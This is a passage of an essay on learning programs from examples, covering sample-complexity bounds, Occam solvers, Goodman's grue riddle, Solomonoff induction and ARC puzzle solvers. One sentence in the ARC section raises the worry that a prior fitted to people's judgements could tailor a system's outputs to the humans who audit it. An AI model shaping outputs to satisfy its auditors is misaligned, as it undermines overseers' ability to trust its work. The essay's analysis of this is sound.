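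Spreadsheet users typically give two or three examples. The figure of 1,450 is enough even in the worst case, and a learner may need far fewer. The calculation allows for every bad program being right on almost 95% of inputs, and for the learner returning the worst program that fits the examples. Many wrong text programs, such as one that always prints "Rashid, R", fail on almost every input. If every wrong program had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right text for a random input, 11 examples would be enough to find the target among 2¹⁰⁰ programs with 95% confidence.

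Informative outputs don't help with rare kinds of input, though. A program that handles every name correctly except the 5% that contain a comma has an 86% chance of passing three random examples. In any language, even if the learner had only one candidate program, it would take 59 random examples, all correct, to bring the chance of missing a 5% error rate below 5%.

The guarantee also covers only inputs from the same source, so it would not extend to Zorn's slash-counting program on a different sheet.

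### What an Occam solver adds

The bound above requires a limit on program length. Without one, a synthesizer could return a lookup table that reproduces every example but gives arbitrary outputs for all other inputs. Large neural networks can fail in a similar way. Singhal and colleagues trained one on 100,000 examples of a rule that depends on whether ten particular positions in a 100-bit string contain an even or odd number of ones. The network fitted every training example but scored 50.7% on new ones, about the same as guessing. By their bound, a program consistent with the examples and as short as the rule itself would almost certainly have been at least 99.5% accurate.

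A synthesizer that always returned the shortest consistent program would avoid this problem, but finding that program can take too long. Singhal and colleagues point out that there are about 1.2 × 10²¹ strings of ten characters. *Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2021) uses a weaker condition from learning theory. An Occam solver is a synthesizer that, with high probability, returns a program at most polynomially larger than the smallest consistent one, and whose program size grows more slowly than the number of examples. This excludes lookup tables, which grow as fast as the number of examples. Ji and colleagues cite a 1987 theorem by Blumer and colleagues that the number of examples an Occam solver needs for a given accuracy is at most polynomial in the size of the target program.

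They show that a leading synthesizer, Eusolver, does not meet the condition. In one case, the target program returns x + 1, y + 1 or z + 1, depending on some comparisons between the inputs. Given nine examples, Eusolver can instead choose the constants from −1 to 5 as its building blocks. These constants are the outputs in the examples, so the program starts to resemble a lookup table. Each constant is short, but Eusolver doesn't limit how many it uses.

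Ji and colleagues then built an Occam solver called PolyGen. On a task that involved finding the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers, PolyGen needed 10 examples and Eusolver needed 393. For the maximum of three numbers, PolyGen needed 12.2 examples on average, while another synthesizer, CVC4, was still wrong on more than 97% of random inputs after 300 examples.

These results support the second premise of the argument from examples better than FlashFill's do. PolyGen's programs consist of integer arithmetic, comparisons and if-then-else, which nobody designed around office work, and its preference for small programs isn't based on data about what users wanted. Still, people chose the test tasks, and those tasks have fairly short programs in this language. Which programs are short depends on the language, so preferring short ones may not be neutral.

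### Why two or three examples can be enough

Many programs are still consistent with three examples, and a literal reading of the examples gives no reason to prefer one of them. If a synthesizer regularly returns the right program anyway, its prior favoured that program, someone chose examples that ruled out the likely alternatives, or both.

The bound shows roughly how much a good prior helps. Suppose a program takes 100 bits in a general-purpose language but 20 in a language with tokens for words, capitals and commas. Using 80 fewer bits reduces the worst-case number of examples by about 1,100. Ranking the programs users tend to want near the top has a similar effect, just as enumeration finds its target sooner when the target is near the front of the list.

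Gulwani's low counts for FlashFill also depended on users giving one example of each format rather than random rows. If a format appears in 5% of the rows, finding one by random sampling takes 20 rows on average, but a user scrolling down the column can spot one immediately. When she corrects a wrong suggestion, the row she chooses is certain to eliminate the synthesizer's current program, but she may have checked hundreds of other rows to find it. The number of examples she types therefore understates her work in specifying the program, and comparing three with 1,450 exaggerates how much the prior must have contributed.

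This is compatible with premise 3, because a well-chosen row eliminates more programs than a random one even if the synthesizer ignores why she chose it. The minimum size of a well-chosen set depends on the class of programs.

Premise 2 is harder to defend if there can only be a few examples, and replacing a human-derived prior with more examples can take a lot of work. At ten seconds each, 1,450 examples would take about four hours to type, and most users could finish the column by hand in that time. For the transit network that Kumar and Garrabrant describe, a single example would be a city and a good plan for it, and producing even three of those would be a major project.

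## Goodman's grue problem and the choice of program language

A preference for short programs, like PolyGen's, leaves open which language to use when measuring their length. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman described a puzzle about emeralds that shows how much can depend on that choice.

Goodman wanted to know which observations support predictions about new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) illustrates the question with two inferences. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives no support to the claim that every man in the room is one. The inferences have the same form, so the difference must lie in the predicates. Goodman called predicates that support such predictions, such as "conducts electricity",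 projectible, and he asked what makes them so.

### Grue and bleen

Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined so far is green, and let t be some time in the future. Goodman defined two new colour words:

- A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.
- A thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green.

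All emeralds could be grue without any of them changing colour. The ones people examine before t would be green, and the others would always have been blue.

Every green emerald that a gemologist records in a notebook before t is also grue. The notebook therefore contains as many cases supporting "all emeralds are grue" as "all emeralds are green", and no counterexample to either. But the first emerald that someone digs up and examines after t will be blue if all emeralds are grue, and green if all emeralds are green.

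Goodman argued that we can't dismiss grue as artificial just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on which words a language starts with. If "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words, the definition of "green" has to mention a time, because a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. The two pairs of definitions are identical except that the words have changed places, so any formal test that counts against grue in one language will count against green in the other.

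Norton (2004) says in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that this symmetry is the only new part of the riddle. Hume had already noted that bread might stop nourishing us, and in 1874 Jevons gave examples of number patterns that hold for a while and then fail. The symmetry adds an apparent proof that no theory of induction could justify preferring green to grue.

### A language in which the odd program is shorter

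The same puzzle comes up in a spreadsheet. Suppose a user converts the first three names in a column to capitals, changing "Anna", "Boris" and "Chen" to "ANNA", "BORIS" and "CHEN". One program consistent with these examples converts every name to capitals. Another converts the first three to capitals and the rest to lower case. If the fourth name is "Dana", the first program produces "DANA" and the second produces "dana".

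An ordinary language for this task might have three instructions. UPPER converts a row to capitals, LOWER converts it to lower case, and FIRST3(p, q) runs p on the first three rows and q on the rest. A Goodman-style language keeps FIRST3 but replaces the other two with UPWER, which converts the first three rows to capitals and the rest to lower case, and LOPPER, which does the reverse.

| What the program does | Ordinary language | Goodman-style language |
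|---|---|---|
| Capitals in every row | UPPER | FIRST3(UPWER, LOPPER) |
| Capitals in three rows, then lower case | FIRST3(UPPER, LOWER) | UPWER |

Each language can express everything the other can. Suppose the prior gives each of the three instructions a probability of 1/3 wherever one can appear. In the ordinary language, UPPER has a probability of 1/3 and FIRST3(UPPER, LOWER) 1/27, so the prior favours capitals throughout by nine to one. In the other language, it favours the switch to lower case by the same odds. The three examples don't change these odds, because both programs predict them perfectly. A fourth example would rule out one of the two programs, but someone could then write a language with FIRST4 and raise the same problem about the fifth row.

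This particular choice never arises when FlashFill runs, because its programs read only the text of an entry and cannot refer to its row number. The designers of the language made the choice before any user typed an example.

### What the riddle threatens

The argument from examples needs its second premise, that examples and a program space not derived from people are enough to pick out the intended program. Someone could use Goodman's riddle to argue against it as follows:

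- Examples do not choose between programs that are both consistent with them.
- Something else therefore has to choose, and in a synthesizer this is the language or the ranking.
- The languages and rankings that choose well reflect human practice.
- So a synthesizer that chooses well needs a model of people.

The claim about examples is true by the definition of consistency. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap offered a way to resist the next step by making the choice on logical grounds. In 1947 he suggested that projectible predicates are purely qualitative, meaning that their definitions refer to no particular time or place. A synthesizer could apply the same rule by rejecting any program that refers to a row number. But Goodman's symmetry is an objection to this rule, because in the second language the program for plain capitals has to refer to the third row.

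Norton has a better reply, which is that the symmetry between green and grue holds only if we ignore almost everything else we know. In ordinary circumstances, other facts distinguish the two. To preserve the symmetry, someone would have to rewrite all of science in grue-like terms, and Norton argues that the two versions of science might then be two notations for the same facts. For example, physicists can add a constant to the gravitational potential everywhere, and the new numbers describe the same field and the same motions. If the two versions of science are related in this way, a theory of induction doesn't have to choose between them.

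In the standard code for English text, small letters are numbered 97 to 122 and capitals 65 to 90, so a computer can capitalise a letter by subtracting 32. UPPER needs only the letter, but UPWER also needs the row number. A manufacturer could make UPWER a single instruction, but its circuit would still need an extra input. The two languages are therefore no longer symmetric once someone has to build them. This doesn't support Carnap's idea that we could choose between them by form alone, since the facts about circuits are not in the examples or in the grammar of either language.

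### Custom, evolution and the geometry of colour

Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", because people have used it, or other words for the same things, in far more predictions. If two conflicting hypotheses fit the past equally well, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this describes how people choose predicates but does not ultimately justify the choice.

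Entrenchment is a rather unsatisfying answer for emeralds, whose colour doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary, but it is a better one for spreadsheets. The fourth row is right if it is what the user wanted, and a record of what earlier users wanted is evidence about that. Gulwani and Jain's learned ranking uses such evidence. Entrenchment thus gives good support to the claim that successful languages and rankings reflect human practice. But a table of how often users have wanted UPPER is only a prior shaped by human practice, so the last step of the argument fails even on Goodman's own account.

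W. V. Quine, who worked closely with Goodman, looked for the source of the bias in biology. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his example of an animal that, once rewarded for responding to a red circle, responds more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine argued that without some innate sense of similarity, all stimuli would be equally alike and no creature could acquire a habit. In a passage that Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, he adds that this sense presumably comes from natural selection, insofar as it fits regularities in nature, and that science later develops more objective standards of similarity.

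Quine's animal is a problem for the last step of the argument, because it has a bias that lets it learn from examples but presumably has no model of what people believe or approve of. The same may be true of core knowledge, the concepts that some psychologists think infants are born with.

In *Induction and Natural Kinds*, Sankey argues that induction is rational because there are real natural kinds, whose members necessarily share their essential properties. A learner whose concepts matched those kinds would generalise well about copper, but it is less clear how this would help with surnames or capital letters, which people invented.

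In *Induction, Conceptual Spaces and AI* (1990), Peter Gärdenfors argues that a theory of induction does not go deep enough if it starts from a given language. He represents concepts as regions in a space, with dimensions such as hue, saturation and brightness for colour. He defines a natural property as a convex region, meaning that any point between two points in the region is also in the region.

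Green is convex, but grue is not once the space includes time. A green emerald examined one year before t and a blue one first examined nine years after t are both grue. The point halfway between them is a blue-green emerald first examined four years after t, which is not grue because it isn't blue.

However, convexity depends on the axes. If the axes placed grue things close together, grue would be convex and green would not. Researchers can derive the usual colour axes from people's judgements of similarity, so a learner with those axes has some information about human perception. It could predict which shades people find alike, but that is very different from predicting what they will approve of. *Conceptual Spaces* (2024) criticises the approach for justifying reasoning only by its success in practice, and recommends a more robust notion of naturalness. Engineers might be content with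 success in practice, but Goodman's problem applies there too, because a system that has succeeded on every task so far could still start failing tomorrow.

### Simplicity and the invariance theorem

A preference for simplicity might supply a bias without relying on custom or evolution. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a very general version of this idea. It concerns predicting how a sequence will continue, but *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that any inductive problem can take that form. Solomonoff's prior for a string x is

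λ_U(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

Here U is a universal machine, which can compute anything any other computer can, and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. The sum covers every program that makes U produce a string beginning with x, except those that only add unnecessary bits to a shorter one. Each extra bit halves a program's weight.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a sequence that begins with ten zeros. A two-line Python program prints zeros forever, while his program for ten zeros followed by endless ones takes six lines. A prior based on program length in Python should therefore assign a higher probability to another zero. But on other machines, which Neth calls "gruesome", the program that switches to ones is shorter. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes Solomonoff's model as a promising universal solution to induction, but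 it also acknowledges that the predicates grue and bleen can make the grue hypothesis simpler.

The standard defence is that the choice of machine makes only a limited difference. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that makes U produce x. The invariance theorem says that for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

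The proof uses an interpreter, a program that lets U run programs written for V. If we put the interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x, U will produce x. U's shortest program for x is therefore longer than V's by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

This is a strong result for long strings. An interpreter of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 bits, which is less than 1% of a million-bit string. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that researchers in algorithmic information theory therefore treat the choice of machine as mostly unimportant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

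The constant can be far too large for the theorem to be useful with three short examples. "ANNA", "BORIS" and "CHEN" have 13 letters in total, which take 104 bits to store at eight bits per letter. If program lengths on two machines can differ by 8,000 bits, the theorem cannot be used to predict which short program will be shortest.

Even a small constant can reverse the choice. Suppose that on U the program for capitals throughout takes 20 bits and the program that switches to lower case takes 40. The prior then favours capitals throughout by 2²⁰ to one, or about a million to one. Now build a machine V that treats programs as follows:

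1. If the first bit is 0, V runs the switching program.
2. If the first bit is 1, V runs the remaining bits exactly as U would.

V is universal, because it can do everything U can with one extra bit. But on V the switching program takes 1 bit and the program for capitals throughout takes 21, so the odds now favor the switching program by about a million to one. The length of the shortest program for any task differs by at most 39 bits between the two machines. The user's three rows can't correct V's bias, because both programs fit them.

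Supporters of Solomonoff's approach can reply that the priors converge. Neth explains that if we fix two machines and then gather more data, their predictions will almost surely come together. A fourth row in capitals would eliminate the program favoured under V. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that if we pick two machines after seeing a sequence, the gap between them can be as large as we like. Whether the user has given three rows or a thousand, some universal machine has a one-bit program that fits them all and switches to lower case in the next row. *Law without law* (2017) discusses a similar case, in which the answer to a yes/no test flips once an observer's data exceeds some very large length N. Its theorem covers what the observer will eventually see, but not what to expect before reaching N.

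A real synthesizer cannot rely even on convergence in the long run, because no algorithm can compute Solomonoff's prior. It would have to use a computable approximation, and Neth shows that two approximations may never agree, because every computable prior gives a probability of zero to some computable sequence. One can construct such a sequence by always choosing a next bit that is no more likely than the alternative under the prior. Two approximations can rule out different sequences in this way, and their predictions may then move further apart with more data. Sterkenburg concludes that every computable learner has a restrictive bias. He thinks it more useful to ask what that bias is, or should be, than to try to approximate a universal predictor.

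### A bias that does not come from a model of people

Goodman's riddle establishes that a learner needs some bias, but not that the bias must come from a model of people, because physics, evolution or the cost of hardware could also supply one. For instance, UPPER needs a simpler circuit than UPWER, so a synthesizer that preferred circuits that are cheaper to build would choose UPPER without any information about users.

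Neural networks provide some evidence that a useful bias can come from a machine's structure. Sterkenburg discusses work by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who set a network's parameters at random and studied which yes/no functions resulted. The network was much more likely to compute functions that a standard compression method could describe briefly, and this did not depend much on how they drew the parameters. Researchers designed the network, but random parameters contain no information about human beliefs or wishes. Such a bias won't suit every task. For example, Singhal and colleagues' network failed on a rule that has a short program.

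Whether a bias from a non-human source is good enough depends on what makes the next output correct. Suppose a user enters the distance a stone falls, which is 4.9 metres after one second, 19.6 after two and 44.1 after three. Gravity determines the correct fourth value, so a system using a language suited to physics could find the formula 4.9t² without any information about the user. When she capitalises three names, the correct fourth output depends on what she wants rather than on a law of nature. If the first three people on her list are managers and she wants only their names in capitals, the switching program is the right one.

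Ranking programs by how much work the hardware must do has the same weakness. After a single example, it would probably favour printing "Rashid, R" in every row, since that takes less work than finding the space in each name. The physics of computers also gives no reason to turn "Mar" into "March".

For office tasks, the claim that good languages and rankings reflect human practice is mostly right, and it counts against the second premise of the argument from examples. A program space with no human influence might be enough for falling stones, but probably not for names and dates. Even for names and dates, the synthesizer needs a prior shaped by human practice, such as a table of the twelve months, not a model of its users.

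## Innate human concepts and the ARC puzzles

Spreadsheet tasks depend on invented conventions, such as the names of the months. The AI researcher François Chollet tried to design tasks that don't need them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of 1,000 puzzles that use coloured grids and no words, arrows or pictures of familiar things. He meant ARC to test how efficiently a person or machine can learn something new. He also pointed out that it is a benchmark for program synthesis, because each puzzle specifies a rule through example inputs and their desired outputs.

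An ARC task has 3.3 examples on average. The solver then gets one new input, or occasionally two or three, and has to produce the output grid, including its size. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer with a single wrong cell scores nothing.

The puzzles therefore provide a way to test the second premise of the argument from examples outside office tasks. If a system could solve them using a program space that people had not shaped, the premise would be much more plausible than it was for names and dates.

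### A task worked by hand

The small task below uses the rule from one of Chollet's figures, in which a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell, and a dot is a black cell.

```
Example 1    R R . . . B B     →    . . . R R B B
             R R . . . B B          . . . R R B B

Example 2    R R .             →    . . .
             . . .                  . . .
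             . . .                  R R .
             B B .                  B B .

New input    B B . . . . . R   →    ?
             B B . . . . R R
```

Most people would probably slide the red shape left until it touches the blue square. But at least three other programs fit both examples.

| Program | Top row of its output | Bottom row of its output |
|---|---|---|
| Slide the whole red shape towards the blue one until they touch | B B . R . . . . | B B R R . . . . |
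| Slide each red cell separately towards the blue shape until something blocks it | B B R . . . . . | B B R R . . . . |
| Slide red to the right in wide grids and down in tall ones, until something blocks it | B B . . . . . R | B B . . . . R R |
| Slide red towards blue by three cells in the first grid, two in the second and one in the next | B B . . . . R . | B B . . . R R . |

Someone who slides the whole shape assumes that touching red cells form one object, which keeps its shape when it moves, and that black cells are empty space. They also assume that the direction of movement depends on where the blue object is, that right is no more special than left, and that the order of the examples carries no information.

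Another example with an L-shaped red object would rule out programs that move the cells separately, just as a second name ruled out many FlashFill programs. But an ARC solver can't ask for more examples, so it needs some of these assumptions from the start.

### Core knowledge

Chollet wanted to state such assumptions openly, and he took his list from the theory of core knowledge, which the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues proposed. According to this theory, human thinking rests on a few early systems of concepts:

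- **Objects.** An object moves as a connected whole, doesn't suddenly appear or vanish, and affects other objects only through contact.
- **Agents.** Some objects have intentions and act efficiently to reach their goals.
- **Number.** People can compare, add and subtract small quantities.
- **Geometry.** People represent distance, direction, and whether one thing is inside another.

Chollet claims that an ARC task requires nothing a person would have to learn beyond these. He calls the concepts innate, while *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a technical report on a competition built around the puzzles, says children acquire them, typically before the age of four. The difference matters little here, since any adult who tries a puzzle already has the concepts. Chollet also notes that other primates largely share them. He reasons that evolution can write only very stable facts about the environment into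 genes, so few of the concepts could be specific to humans.

The concepts on the list are loosely defined. In one of Chollet's figures an object is any group of neighbouring cells, and in another it is a group of cells with the same colour. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) argues that the knowledge ARC requires is enormously open-ended, since even recognising an object can depend on context. Chollet acknowledges that psychologists have not settled which concepts are innate, and that ARC may not capture them correctly.

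Goal-directedness, unlike the other items, is a concept about agents. In Chollet's example, if we see one object following another, we may infer that the first is pursuing and the second is fleeing. A system that makes such inferences has the beginnings of a model of people, so this is the part of core knowledge that should worry Kumar and Garrabrant.

ARC's grids don't represent time, and Chollet says the idea of a goal is likely to help solvers but may not be strictly necessary. In the task above, "red is trying to reach blue" and "shift red until there is no gap" lead to the same grid. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) states the rule of a more complicated puzzle without mentioning a goal: a green line extends until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall. A person may find it easier to see the green line as heading somewhere, but a program can apply the rule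 using only the geometry.

### Languages that encode the concepts

Chollet suggested that a solver could be a synthesizer that has core knowledge written into its domain-specific language and ranks programs by simplicity or learned likelihood. He thought writing the language was the critical step.

He also didn't expect the simplest consistent program to be reliable. Suppose a learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". A very short program could label numbers above zero "true" and all others "false". If the correct label for −0.1 is "true", that program gets it wrong, while a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

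Several researchers have nevertheless built solvers that prefer short descriptions in a hand-designed language. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) uses the same kind of sum as Hsu and colleagues' learner, with a model of the grids in place of a grammar, and so does a later system, *MADIL* (2025). Without a model, MADIL uses log₂ 10 bits (about 3.3) for each cell, plus a few bits for the size of the grid. The cells of the first input above would take about 47 bits. A language with a short instruction for rectangles could describe the same grid in fewer bits, as a red square and a blue square on black. The saving depends on the designer having given rectangles a short instruction, the same issue that arose with UPPER and UPWER.

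Such languages work moderately well. In Liao and Gu's comparison of solvers, a brute-force search over rules, with no training data, scored 40% on a private set of the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a newer solver that has no neural network and guides its search with pattern-matchers for core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, for $0.000035 per task. These scores show that writing human concepts into a solver helps, but not that a solver would fail without them.

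### CompressARC

Liao and Gu tested how well a solver can perform with almost no data. Their system, CompressARC, is a neural network with 76,000 adjustable numbers, which start at random values. It trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, including the new input but not the answer.

CompressARC treats the puzzle as something to compress. It looks for a short description of all the grids, with the missing output left free, on the assumption that the shortest description will fill the gap sensibly. The procedure is as follows:

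1. Draw a set of random numbers, z, from a distribution that the system can adjust.
2. Run z through the network, which gives a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid.
3. Add up two costs. One is the information in z, measured by how far its distribution has moved from a standard one. The other is the number of bits needed to correct the network's predictions for the known grids.
4. Adjust the network and the distribution of z slightly to reduce the total, and repeat 2,000 times.

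CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle and, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), runs on a single consumer graphics card. It solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, while a standard image-processing network trained on the examples of one puzzle at a time solved 0.75%. Neither system had any other data, so nearly all of the difference must come from CompressARC's design and the quantity it minimises.

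CompressARC's design includes quite a few assumptions. Swapping two colours in a puzzle, reordering the examples, or rotating or flipping the grids changes its calculations in the same way. It therefore treats red and blue, or left and right, alike unless it uses bits to distinguish them. In the hand-worked task, this counts against the program that always moves red to the right in wide grids, and against the one that moves it by three cells, then two, then one. Other parts of the network can shift a pattern by one cell, add up values along a row, or carry the largest value so far across the grid. The network also has separate arrays for combinations such as colour and direction.

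CompressARC can develop something like a way of finding objects during training, although Liao and Gu do not list a component for it. In a puzzle they call "Color the Boxes", light blue lines divide each grid into boxes, and a box's position determines its colour, such as red at the top and green on the right. After 50 steps, CompressARC's answer had the light blue lines in the right places. After 150 steps, neighbouring cells had similar colours, and after 200 the patches of colour stopped at the lines. By step 350, most boxes had the right colour for their position.

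When Liao and Gu examined z afterwards, only four of its arrays still held information. These stored where the lines were and which colour went with which direction. In some repeats, one of the four went to zero, and the system then typically failed to find the answer.

Human knowledge affected the network, even though those arrays contain nothing about people. Liao and Gu did not train the network on ARC's training puzzles, but they used the puzzles to decide which assumptions to build into it. Gulwani used help forums in a similar way when he designed FlashFill's language.

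### The Tiny Recursive Model and other small networks

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) built fewer assumptions into her Tiny Recursive Model and used more data. The model has two layers and seven million parameters. It keeps the puzzle's input, its current answer, and a set of intermediate results. It updates the intermediate results six times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this cycle many times.

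The model scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek R1, a language model from early 2025 with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8% and 1.3%. A model evidently does not need to understand language to solve a fair number of these puzzles.

The Tiny Recursive Model trained on ARC puzzles and 160 similar ones from ConceptARC. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 altered versions of each example by swapping colours and by rotating, flipping and shifting grids. For a new puzzle, the system gives the answer that comes up most often across the altered versions. The model therefore gets the information that colour and orientation don't usually matter from the altered copies rather than from the network's structure. Structure still matters, though. Attention lets the calculation for one cell draw flexibly on all the others, and when she replaced it with a simpler kind of layer, the score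 on ARC-AGI-1 fell to 29.6%.

The training puzzles can teach a network core knowledge without anyone programming it in. Chollet designed the training set to cover all the concepts, and Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, says every concept in the evaluation puzzles appears there. Vakde trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles alone and got 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Liao and Gu's comparison gives a rough idea of how much the training set contributes. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 31% when trained only on the test puzzles and 40.3% when trained on the training set as well.

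Small networks have improved since then. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

### Puzzles that people designed for people

People designed ARC for other people. Chollet wrote the original tasks by hand and checked that at least one of three people could solve each one. According to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, ARC-AGI-2's designers kept only tasks that at least two people had solved in two attempts or fewer. This selects for rules that are simple in human terms, so a solver with human concepts has an advantage.

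The claim that only a solver with human concepts could solve the puzzles is much stronger, and CompressARC is the best evidence against it. Its main assumptions are symmetries, which someone could state without mentioning people and which would be just as natural in physics. But it solves only a fifth of the puzzles, and its designers chose those symmetries after looking at puzzles a person had made. The Tiny Recursive Model and Vakde's network score higher, but their scores don't settle the question because both could learn human concepts from the training set.

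In a sense, people also determine the right answer. Moving each red cell separately is a good rule, and it is wrong in the task above only because the designer had whole objects in mind. In this respect ARC is more like the column of names in capitals than the falling stone, so the solver needs to favour the rules that a human designer would tend to choose.

Such a preference is a human-shaped prior, but a very thin one, which contains less about people than FlashFill's tokens do.

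Having the concepts isn't enough to solve the puzzles, either. The same forum post cites a study of 1,729 people recruited online, who averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. About ten people tried each task, and 99% of the evaluation tasks were solved by at least one person, so some of the errors were probably slips.

### Replacing the examples with words

*Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (2021) tested whether words could replace ARC's examples. Participants called describers looked at the examples for a task and wrote instructions. Others, called builders, read the instructions without seeing the examples and tried to produce the output for a new input. The resulting dataset is called LARC. For 354 of the 400 tasks, or 88%, at least one description enabled a builder to succeed.

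The 88% figure counts every task with at least one success, and the researchers used an algorithm to direct participants' effort towards finding descriptions that worked, so it isn't the success rate of a typical description. Still, it shows that words can replace the examples entirely for most of these tasks, at least between people.

Verbal instructions can also exclude programs that the examples allow. "Slide the red shape, without changing it, until it touches the blue one" rules out moving the cells separately, which both examples in the hand-worked task allow. To follow the instruction, a reader must know what counts as a shape and what counts as touching, the same concepts that someone working from the examples would use. This weakens the contrast in the first premise of the argument from examples, because a solver that learns from grids can do without English but still needs some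 of the concepts that English speakers use to understand the instructions.

Language may be a convenient way to give a machine those concepts. *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022) describes networks that began with no knowledge and learned a set of tasks together with representations of people's written descriptions of them. This gave the networks more human-like biases. Using programs instead of descriptions had a similar effect, especially when the programs came from a language with a library of reusable parts, so a network can acquire such biases without sentences. However, the tasks came from human priors, and a library that shortens programs for those tasks will reflect what people find natural.

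A more direct method is to fit the prior to people's answers. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) does this with the formula

p(program) = Σ p(sentence) p(program | sentence),

where the sum covers sentences that could describe the program. A program is therefore probable if people would be likely to express it in words. The probabilities come from a large pretrained language model and a small network trained on human judgements.

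A prior trained to match people's judgements is a much riskier source of bias than CompressARC's symmetries, because it partly predicts those judgements. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits applies if the same people later check the system's output.

### ARC scores in late 2026

Large models can now do most of what ARC was meant to test. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning score in the annual competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% in 2026.

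ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, changed the format to small games with no instructions and no input-output examples. At each step, the player gets only a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out what counts as winning (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

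That gap closed within the year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry only its written notes from one move to the next, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning. With hidden reasoning kept, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By December, according to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with hidden reasoning kept and 70.3% with notes only. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best notes-only score, at 81.2%.

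These scores provide little evidence about whether human concepts are necessary, because the models learned from vast amounts of human writing. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) raises the possibility that language models could acquire core knowledge that way. Kumar and Garrabrant would also want to avoid such models, since the same training teaches the models a lot about what people believe and approve of.

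While playing these games, GPT-6 Astra made up a compact notation for the objects, their positions and its planned moves. One of its plans reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers attached to the verbs refer to coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize calls this notation a domain-specific language. Chollet had expected a person to create such a language.

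## Language models in place of hand-designed program languages

Gulwani wrote FlashFill's language, search method and first ranking by hand. Since 2016, researchers have built neural networks to do this work, first to guide the search, then to write the programs, and eventually to design the language. Each change moved some of the human knowledge out of the language and into the network's training data, so the second premise of the argument from examples now depends largely on where that data comes from.

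### Predicting which operations a program needs

*DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) kept a hand-designed language and trained a neural network to speed up the search. The language processes lists of integers. One of its programs keeps the negative numbers in a list, multiplies them by four, sorts them and reverses the order. It turns [−17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11] into [−12, −20, −32, −36, −68]. The output contains clues to the program, since its numbers are all negative, all multiples of four, and in descending order.

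The network learns to recognise such clues. Given five examples, it estimates how likely each of 34 operations is to appear in the program. The search starts with programs built from the most probable operations, and adds the next most probable one each time it finds no solution. Balog and colleagues assume that searching all programs with T steps and C available operations takes time proportional to Cᵀ. The program above has four steps and uses six of the 34 operations, counting "negative" and "times four" separately. Searching with only those six would take 6⁴/34⁴, or about a thousandth, of the time needed to search with all 34.

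In a test on 500 three-step programs, the search solved 60% of the tasks within 27 milliseconds each. When it instead ordered the operations by how common they were overall, it needed 861 milliseconds. The training programs were generated by automatically listing programs the language could express, so the network did not learn from programs written by people. Balog and colleagues measured only how fast the search found a consistent program, not whether it was the intended one.

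### Writing the whole program

*RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017) trained a network to write the program itself. The network reads the examples one character at a time, then writes a program in a language much like FlashFill's, with parts for words, numbers, capitals and common separators.

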